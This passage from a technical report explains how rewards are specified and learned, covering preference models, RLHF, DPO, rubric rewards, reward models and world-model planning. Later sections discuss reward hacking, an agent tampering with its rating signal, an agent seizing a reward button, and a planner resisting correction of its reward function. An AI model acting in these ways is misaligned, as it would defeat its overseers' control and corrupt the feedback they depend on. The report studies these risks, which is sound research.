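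They also tried removing length from the features. After fine-tuning, this gave 83.7 percent with a frozen classifier and 84.6 percent with a retrained one, so retraining hardly mattered any more. For the model that had never seen supervised fine-tuning, removing length raised PARED's win rate from 72.1 to 84.6 percent, a much bigger gain than retraining had brought. The algorithm learned the weights well enough in both cases, and the improvement came from a person deciding that length shouldn't count.

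## Predicting the reward from human judgements

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert to demonstrate the task, and some tasks have no expert. People can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but they can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that uses such comparisons. People compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains with the network's output as its reward.

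### Why judge instead of demonstrate

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) make the general case for learning a reward from human judgements in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. For example, a spectator can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves won it, because the learning algorithm has the job of working out which moves mattered. A system that learns only from demonstrations rarely gets far beyond the demonstrator, who has to know the right moves.

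Leike and colleagues admit that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer takes as much work as giving it. They propose asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write. This helps only if the judge can tell a wrong explanation from a right one. Judges also can't evaluate what they don't see, such as a cyclist that a taxi passenger never noticed. The standard rewards for simulated robots penalize large forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because forces aren't visible in a video.

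A reward model saves people from rewarding the agent by hand through what may be thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues' judges had to look at less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. Leike and colleagues add that keeping the reward model separate lets engineers check the objective independently of the behaviour and switch to a better learning algorithm later.

### From a comparison to a reward

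Suppose the taxi company shows a passenger two clips and asks which ride was better. Passengers aren't consistent, so the company again needs a behavioural model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the usual one by assuming that the passenger perceives the reward of each clip plus some random noise. The passenger then prefers clip 1 if

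$$r_1+\epsilon_1 > r_2+\epsilon_2, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \epsilon_2-\epsilon_1 < r_1-r_2$$

If the two noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of preferring clip 1 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

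This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Chess ratings work much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Christiano and colleagues calculate a clip's reward by adding up the predicted rewards of its steps. Suppose the model currently gives the three steps of clip 1 rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and those of clip 2 rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, where the last step is a hard brake. The totals are 1.4 and 0.4, a difference of 1, so the model predicts a 73 percent probability that the passenger will choose clip 1.

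Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With $r_w$ for the winner's total and $r_l$ for the loser's, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the passenger makes the expected choice, clip 1, and 1.31 if the passenger chooses clip 2. Choosing clip 2 also causes a larger correction. If training adjusted the two totals directly with a step size of 1, a choice of clip 1 would move each total by 0.27 and widen the gap from 1 to 1.54, while a choice of clip 2 would move each by 0.73 and reverse the gap to −0.46. One comparison can't show which moment the passenger disliked, because every step in a clip gets the same correction. The model has to learn that hard brakes are bad from many clips, some with hard brakes and some without.

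Christiano and colleagues also let people call two clips equal, which counts as half a choice for each. They assumed that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted probability of any choice never falls below 5 percent. This limits the effect of a careless answer on the learned reward.

### The same inference as IRL

With two options, the Boltzmann rule is the same formula, so a reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73 percent for both the passenger and the toll-road driver. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes preference learning as a search for the same hidden reward as in IRL, using different evidence.

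A demonstration is a choice of one answer from all possible answers, while a comparison is a choice between two. Zeng and colleagues show that the IRL model's likelihood becomes the Bradley–Terry likelihood when the model is restricted to two answers and the starting policy treats all answers as equally likely. Both kinds of evidence can therefore inform a single reward function, as they do in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

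Comparisons have two practical advantages. The denominator has only two terms, rather than a term for every possible path or answer, so fitting the model doesn't require solving a planning problem. The researcher can also choose a pair that distinguishes between rival sets of weights, as the second pair of routes did in the toll example. Christiano and colleagues tried to automate this choice by training three reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

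Because the formula is shared, the inferred reward can be wrong here too if people don't choose as the Boltzmann rule assumes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons only give information about differences in reward, so adding 5 to the score of every answer changes none of the predictions.

### Backflips and endless rallies

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. For most tasks, contractors read one or two sentences of instructions and then compared clips lasting one to two seconds. They took three to five seconds per comparison.

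On eight simulated-robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the real reward, although each human result came from a single run. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human judges did better than simulated judges that followed the real reward perfectly. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which amounts to a shaping bonus.

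Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a comparable agent trained on the real score. An agent that moves at random rarely scores in Enduro because it rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

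The researchers then taught the one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. For the Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips came from an untrained player, so the reward model had learned only part of what mattered. The full method therefore has people compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training.

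People still write the instructions and choose the length of the clips. They don't set any weights, but the goal becomes a single quantity even earlier than it does with a hand-written formula. A passenger who prefers a fast, bumpy ride to a slow, smooth one has already traded comfort against speed, and the company learns only which ride the passenger preferred.

### The pipeline for language models

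For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is usually treated as one action with one reward. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the standard pipeline, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers.
2. Generate several answers to each prompt and ask people which they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model to their choices.
4. Train the language model to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

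Developers can then return to step 2 with answers from the new policy, for the same reason that Christiano and colleagues kept collecting clips.

The reward model is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, that layer could take a weighted sum of 4,096 internal features. This has the same form as Abbeel and Ng's reward, $w\cdot\phi$. Because training produces the features, nobody has to choose them, but they are also hard to interpret.

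The penalty in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from step 1, the KL divergence for a prompt $x$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours answers $y$ that the old one rarely gave. Training then maximizes

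$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20 percent of the time and answer B 80 percent, and the reward model scores A one point higher than B. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives A 40 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, it gives A 97 percent of the time. Without the penalty, it would always give A, even if the difference in score were tiny.

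Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves too far may exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured how the reward model's score diverges from real quality as that distance grows. The reward model produces the score, but people write the instructions for raters and set $\beta$, which determines how far to trust that score.

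### A reward model inside the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model. The trick is to read the formula for the best policy backwards. If a reward function determines the best policy, then the policy also reveals the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Substituting the policy for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

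$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose that $\beta=1$ and training has moved both answers in the last example to 50 percent. A is now 2.5 times as likely as before and B is 0.625 times as likely, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the policy implicitly predicts that people prefer A 80 percent of the time. If raters prefer A more often than that, training will raise its probability further. DPO therefore still reduces each answer to one number, and developers still set $\beta$ and the instructions for raters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

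DPO and RLHF aren't fully equivalent, however. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and raters prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, so a policy that nearly always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated, can have as low a loss as one that always gives the first. RLHF avoids this because its penalty rules out answers that the starting model never gives.

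Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be necessary to get the most out of a language model, but the evidence they cite supports a weaker claim. In one comparison judged by GPT-4, the RLHF model won 42 percent of the time, the DPO model won 30 percent, and the rest were ties. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model against 17 reward models. The best resulting model beat a comparable DPO model, but most of those trained with decent reward models only matched it.

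### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the model of human judgement with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code on test cases. Zeng and colleagues quote the rewards used in one attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained gets 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one. It also gets 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for an incorrect one, and −2 if the answer is missing or unreadable. A wrong answer in the right format therefore scores −0.5.

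People chose all five of those numbers and decided to add them up, so the reward is again written by hand and has the usual problem of leaving things out. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on rule-based rewards, and the model mixed languages in its answers. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning and preference-based training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that checking an answer doesn't determine what to reward or by how much. Developers may also care about style or length. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate versions of the model for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty, which sets how much reward the model loses for extra reasoning.

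Developers also no longer need to write every task themselves. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that generates tasks together with their solutions and reward signals. The paper attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better data and training environments, and none to new algorithms. Because people specify the pipeline rather than each reward, they are less likely to examine any single reward carefully.

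### Rubrics

Medical advice has no answer key, but a doctor can list what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write such a list, or rubric, for each prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria. A second model then checks an answer against each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

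A checkable reward is the special case with a single criterion. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is to recommend emergency care. An answer that recommends it and avoids the pitfall, but does nothing else, scores 1.9 out of 2.9. An answer that meets every criterion except recommending emergency care gets the same score, though a doctor would not consider the two equally good.

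Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with the labels but no numbers, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum. People don't have to choose weights this way, but the trade-offs happen inside the judge and are harder to inspect.

On 1,000 test prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, a model trained on a judge's plain ratings scored 23.9 percent. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 percent, and giving it a generated rubric instead helped about as much, raising the score to 32.0 percent. Combining the two by generating the rubric from a reference answer raised it further to 35.9 percent, slightly above the 34.8 percent for rubrics written by people.

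In the main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the rewards in training and graded the results, which may have inflated the scores. A model trained on science rubrics provides a check, because its test was multiple choice and the scoring didn't depend on GPT-4o mini's judgement. On that test, the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7 percent, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench.

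The formula for combining criteria also affects the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of scoring criteria that describe harmful content. HealthBench subtracts their points from the total but leaves them out of the denominator. The alternative gives credit for avoiding the harm and includes those points in the denominator. An answer that earns 6 of 10 positive points but makes an error worth −4 would score 2 out of 10 (20 percent) under the first method and 6 out of 14 (43 percent) under the second.

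People do less and less of the judging in these systems. To train a judge to apply rubrics, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models score each answer on each criterion and takes the median as the correct score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall rating and programmed checks into one reward.

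### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model returns only a number, while a generative reward model writes an assessment from which a program extracts the score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, the model writes principles for judging answers to the given question, critiques each answer against them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

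Because the judge's text varies between runs, the researchers can run the judge several times and add up the scores. If answer A gets 7, 6 and 8 while answer B gets 7, 8 and 5, A wins by 21 to 20. A single run could have produced a tie or the opposite result.

Good principles help weaker judges most. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the open model Gemma-2-27B chose correctly 59.1 percent of the time without principles, 64.0 percent with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0 percent with principles from GPT-4o. The researchers kept only the GPT-4o principles that led to the correct verdict, so the 68.0 percent figure is closer to an upper bound than a fair estimate. GPT-4o gained less than two points from the same principles.

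Liu, Wang and colleagues train the judge with a reward of +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best in the data, and −1 otherwise. This reward includes no check on the judge's written reasons. The reasons may make a verdict easier to review, but the training doesn't guarantee that the judge based its verdict on them.

DeepSeek-V4 uses this approach instead of conventional reward models for tasks that a program can't easily check. Its developers write training data with rubrics, and the language model being trained also judges the answers. They report that this needs only a small set of human annotations and describe the scoring as highly robust. That is a strong claim, because a blind spot in the model can affect both its answers and its grading.

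DeepSeek-V4 also combines its goals at an unusual point, when a single model learns to imitate more than ten specialist models. Its developers first train each specialist for an area such as mathematics or coding, with its own rewards. They then train the single model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. The weights determine the trade-off between areas, and people usually set them by how important they consider each specialist.

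### Testing reward models

Researchers test a reward model by giving it answers whose relative quality they already know. RewardBench 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives it one good answer and three bad ones for most prompts, so random guessing scores 25 percent on those. The final score is an unweighted average over six areas, including safety, mathematics and factual accuracy. Other benchmarks test how well models judge the work of agents. In *OSReward* (2026), 27 judge models read the record of an agent's work on a computer and classify it as a success or failure.

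*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), from October, reports these scores, in percent:

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 61.1 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Skywork, a conventional reward model that returns only a number, easily beats a general-purpose Qwen model four times its size. This seems to be weak evidence against DeepSeek's decision to drop conventional reward models, because the Qwen models are a weak comparison. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 percent as a judge on RewardBench 2, much closer to the best Skywork model's 84.1 percent. That Skywork model did worst, at 66.3 percent, on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u", which a few lines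 of code could check perfectly.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks among answers better than it predicts the results of training with it. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to each of many test questions. The quality of the picks correlated strongly with the models' RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). In reinforcement learning, though, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training.

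Some of the highest-scoring reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiments hardly improved the language model they were used to train. These reward models had started from a different base model than the language model had. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a new reward model from the same base as their language model, using the recipe of the top-ranked reward model, rather than simply downloading the top-ranked one.

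## Predicting the reward inside a learned model of the world

A reward model can score a completed ride, but a taxi that plans ahead also has to score rides it hasn't taken yet. If it can predict that a left turn leads into a traffic jam, and how many points it would lose there, it doesn't have to drive into the jam to find out. Model-based reinforcement learning gives an agent this ability. The model consists of a transition function and a reward function, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. An agent that learns both from experience has a world model, and the part that predicts rewards is its reward predictor.

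With a world model, the agent can estimate the return of a sequence of $H$ actions without carrying them out:

$$\hat J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r(\hat s_k,a_k)$$

The hats mark predictions. The agent can search for the sequence with the highest total predicted reward, or it can train a policy on many imagined sequences.

The company already has a formula for the reward, but its programmers usually can't apply it to an imagined state. Such a state is usually a list of numbers that a neural network computes, with no entry labelled "kilometres to the destination". The programmers therefore train a network to estimate what the formula would give.

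### Searching ahead with MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, learns to play games without knowing their rules. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. Encode the observations so far as a hidden state, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$.
2. Imagine an action and predict its reward and the next hidden state, $(r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$.
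3. Estimate the value of that state and the probabilities of good next actions, $(p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones, then act on the results. This procedure is Monte Carlo tree search.

Suppose a taxi using this method compares two plans of two steps each. The reward predictor estimates the reward for each step, and the value function estimates the total discounted reward after them. On the motorway slip road, the taxi predicts rewards of −0.1 and −0.1, then a state with a value of 9. With $\gamma=0.99$, this plan scores $-0.1-0.099+8.82\approx 8.6$. On the ordinary road, it predicts rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, then a state with a value of 6, for a score of about 6.9.

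To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, imagines the same $K$ actions from the same starting point, and compares its predictions with what happened. Leaving out a standard penalty on large network weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]$$

The first term is the reward loss, whose target $u$ is the real reward received at that step (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023). If the real reward was 0.9 and the prediction was 0.5, a squared-error loss would add 0.16 and training would push the prediction up. The value target $z$ comes from later results. For Atari games, it is the n-step return, which is the sum of the next few real rewards and an estimate of the rest (*MiniZero*, 2023). The policy target $\pi$ records how often the search tried each action.

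None of the three terms measures how closely the hidden state resembles the real scene, so the model only has to keep what helps it predict rewards, values and good actions. This saves a lot of work, but the model can also leave out things that are missing from the reward. If the taxi's reward leaves out motion sickness, training doesn't require the model to keep track of it.

MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. In the Atari game Asteroids, it scored about 607,000 points, compared with about 36,500 for a human player. All these games supply their own reward, as a score or a final result. AssistanceZero, which the next section covers, applies a related search to an assistant that doesn't know its user's goal.

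### Training in imagination with Dreamer

The Dreamer agents, a series that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, use their world model mainly to train a policy on imagined experience. The policy can then act without searching. Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to do this without playing the game. That matters for robots and taxis, because a half-trained policy is dangerous on a real road.

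Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. In the first phase, it learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, it learned to predict actions and rewards for a given task. If $h_t$ is the network's summary of the game at time $t$, the reward part of the loss is

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p_\theta(r_{t+n}\mid h_t)$$

This is the same kind of logarithmic loss that trains reward models, applied here to the present reward and the next eight.

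In the third phase, the policy acted inside the world model, and reinforcement learning improved it using the reward predictor's score for each imagined step. A value function estimated the rewards beyond the end of each imagined sequence. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the one learned from human players, much like the penalty in RLHF.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against overoptimistic predictions. Half of their training clips showed players completing one of the tasks, but they didn't train the video predictions on those clips, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict too many. They also prevented the task from directly influencing the predicted video, so asking for a diamond can make one appear only by changing what the agent does.

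The researchers ran 1,000 hour-long test episodes in the real game. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for an agent that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and copied the human players. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7 percent of episodes. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get one. When a person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, 14 worked, compared with five in the best rival model. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed.

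### Forecasting a goal that someone else has set

Dreamer 4's reward came from the event log of the recorded games. Hafner and colleagues chose 20 tasks, gave a reward when the log recorded that a player had completed one, and set the order in which the agent should attempt them on the way to a diamond. The choice of intermediate tasks mattered a great deal because, at the discount factor they used, 0.997 per action, a reward 24,000 actions away counts for almost nothing. The reward predictor learned to recognise success, which the researchers had defined for each task.

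The same is true whenever a predictor learns from a reward that somebody has already defined. With the crash penalty of 3 from the first section, the taxi's formula gives +1 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. A perfect reward predictor would forecast those numbers, and a good planner would choose the crash. Better prediction helps the agent pursue the formula more efficiently, even where the formula is wrong. A MuZero agent trained on the CoastRunners score could likewise discover the lagoon while planning with its learned model.

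A reward predictor helps with specification only if the signal it learns from contains human judgement. If passengers rate each ride and the network learns to predict their ratings, the network is a reward model inside a world model. It has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other reward model, but it also lets people judge behaviour before it happens.

### Asking people about imagined rides

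Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of things the agent had really done. For a taxi, this means that nobody can label a crash until the taxi has crashed. ReQueST, the method that Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose, asks about imagined behaviour instead:

1. Learn a world model from existing experience, such as random movement.
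2. Use it to generate hypothetical behaviour that would be informative to label.
3. Ask the user to label that behaviour with rewards.
4. Train several reward models on the labels, then return to step 2.
5. Once the reward is good enough, let the agent plan with it and act.

ReQueST looks for four kinds of query in step 2. One maximises disagreement between the reward models, to find where their predictions are uncertain. Another maximises predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the model wrongly rates highly. A third minimises predicted reward, to learn about bad states, and the last looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled. For the taxi, the second kind might be a ride that cuts across a playground. The user would give it a bad score without a real taxi having to drive there.

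Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. It needed fewer labels than methods adapted from earlier work, and its reward models transferred better to new environments. It also detected reward hacking before the agent acted. The best kind of query depended on the task and on how much data the user had already provided. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) notes that each query in the navigation task was only one step long. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether real people can judge long imagined plans. Reddy and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that users can label behaviour with rewards.

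Making queries more informative can also make them less realistic. The most informative ride may be unlike anything in the world model's training data, and the model's prediction may then be nonsense. If an imagined taxi passes through a wall and arrives early, a user could reasonably give it a high score, which would train the reward model to assign high reward to a mistake in the world model.

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, therefore ask people instead which of two imagined clips is more physically realistic. They use the Bradley–Terry formula from the last section, but replace the reward of a clip with the log-probability that the world model gives it. They then use the answers to correct the world model instead of the reward. This takes many more labels, because one choice between two clips gives little information about physical laws. Even with a program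 supplying perfect answers, learning simple worlds from scratch took around a million labels to match learning from 1,000 observed transitions.

Repairing an existing model takes fewer labels if the questions focus on places where the model is uncertain. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 labels chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the researchers chose the places at random. A planner can still exploit the remaining errors, and a theorem discussed later in this report suggests that some exploitation of an imperfect model is unavoidable.

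### How small errors add up

An imagined ride starts from a real state, but from the second step onwards the model has to work from its own predictions. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, give a bound on the damage. Let $\varepsilon_F$ be the largest error in predicting the next state from a correct one, and $\varepsilon_R$ the largest error in the reward predicted for a correct state. $L_F$ measures how much one step can magnify an existing error in the state, and $L_R$ how much the predicted reward can change per unit of that error. After $k$ imagined steps, the error in the predicted reward is at most

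$$\Delta_k\;\leq\; L_R\,\varepsilon_F\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}L_F^{\,i}\;+\;\varepsilon_R$$

The first term comes from drift in the imagined state and the second from the reward predictor itself. If errors neither grow nor shrink between steps ($L_F=1$) and there is no discounting, the error in the return over $H$ steps is at most

$$\frac{L_R\,\varepsilon_F\,H(H-1)}{2}+\varepsilon_R H$$

Suppose the taxi's imagined position drifts by up to 0.1 metres per step, each metre of drift changes the predicted reward by up to 0.1 points, and the reward predictor is otherwise accurate to 0.01 points. The predicted return can then be wrong by 0.55 points over 10 steps and by 50.5 points over 100. Only 1 of those 50.5 points comes from the reward predictor's own error, so improving the predictor would barely help.

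The magnification factor $L_F$ matters even more. With $L_F=0.9$, the drift never exceeds ten times the one-step error. With $L_F=1.1$, the bound reaches almost 138,000 times the one-step error after 100 steps. The return lost by choosing the wrong plan can be twice the error in the predicted return, because the planner may overestimate the plan it picks and underestimate the best one.

These are worst cases, and real errors may be much smaller. Song and Cai tested six models on simulated networks of 50 connected nodes, and five of them had a lower median state error after 48 steps than after one. Yet the loss from bad plans was substantially larger at 32 steps than at one, so state error is evidently a poor guide to plan quality.

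Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found the same with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One world model had half the prediction error of another, but the robot planned about equally well with both. Penalizing plans where the model was uncertain, a common precaution, raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 percent because the model's uncertainty was often low near obstacles. A small network trained on records of real collisions cut the rate to 14 percent, and a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut it to 1 percent. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot can't see everything and a small error can cause a sudden failure. Driving seems to be such a setting, so a taxi company should probably test its crash predictions directly instead of relying on the average accuracy of its world model.

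### Planning for a good ride or for a good rating

Suppose passengers rate the taxi on a tablet, and the taxi discovers a plan that would make the tablet record five stars for every ride. Whether it prefers this plan depends on what it is maximising. Tom Everitt and colleagues, who study how agents might tamper with their rewards, distinguish an agent that plans to receive a high signal from one that evaluates imagined futures with its current reward function:

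$$\text{signal: }\max\sum_k \hat u_k \qquad\qquad \text{current reward: }\max\sum_k R_{\text{now}}(\hat s_k,a_k)$$

Here $\hat u_k$ is the reading the taxi expects to receive at step $k$. Under the first rule, a plan to alter the tablet scores very well. Under the second, the plan scores badly because the taxi applies its current reward function to the imagined ride, in which it spends ten minutes on the tablet while the passenger is late.

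This protection depends on what the current function has learned. If every five-star rating in the data followed a good ride, the ratings are equally consistent with rewarding good rides and rewarding five stars on the tablet. A network that learned to reward five stars on the tablet would favour tampering even under the second rule. If the company intends to correct the reward function tomorrow, a capable planner using the current function could also try to prevent the correction, because it may score as a loss under the current function.

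Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would feel good, but they judge the plan to take it by the values they have now, before the drug changes them. Some people with an alcohol problem even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. This is admirable in a person but worrying in a machine whose programmers are relying on the reward function to control it.

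Byrnes expects many agents to fall somewhere between the two rules. An agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button will probably try to take control of the button, but it won't necessarily cut open the wall and connect the wires behind it. One commenter on his post called this balance delicate, because a slightly smarter agent might see that the wire is what matters. Byrnes replied that understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person addicted to it.

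### Combining measurements into a reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a reward that comes partly from the world and partly from the user. They argue that if an expert judges an agent's advice in advance, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They would rather base the reward on measured results. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better source of reward than an expert who has only read the recipe.

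In their sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. The network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked if the user asks to get fitter, or return exam results if the user asks to learn Spanish. A world model could forecast how these measurements would change if the agent recommended a gym or a health podcast.

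The user's satisfaction then corrects the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, which one could write as

$$\max_\phi\; U(\pi_\phi) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\phi\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measurements, $\phi$ for the settings of the reward network and $U$ for the user's satisfaction with the resulting behaviour. If the agent pushes for more steps until the user complains of exhaustion, the network should give less weight to steps and more to sleep. The formula has the same structure as the one in *RDA*, with the user's satisfaction as the score.

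Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this. An agent told to make paperclips could have its reward changed when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for each other. They admit that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

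### When correction comes too late

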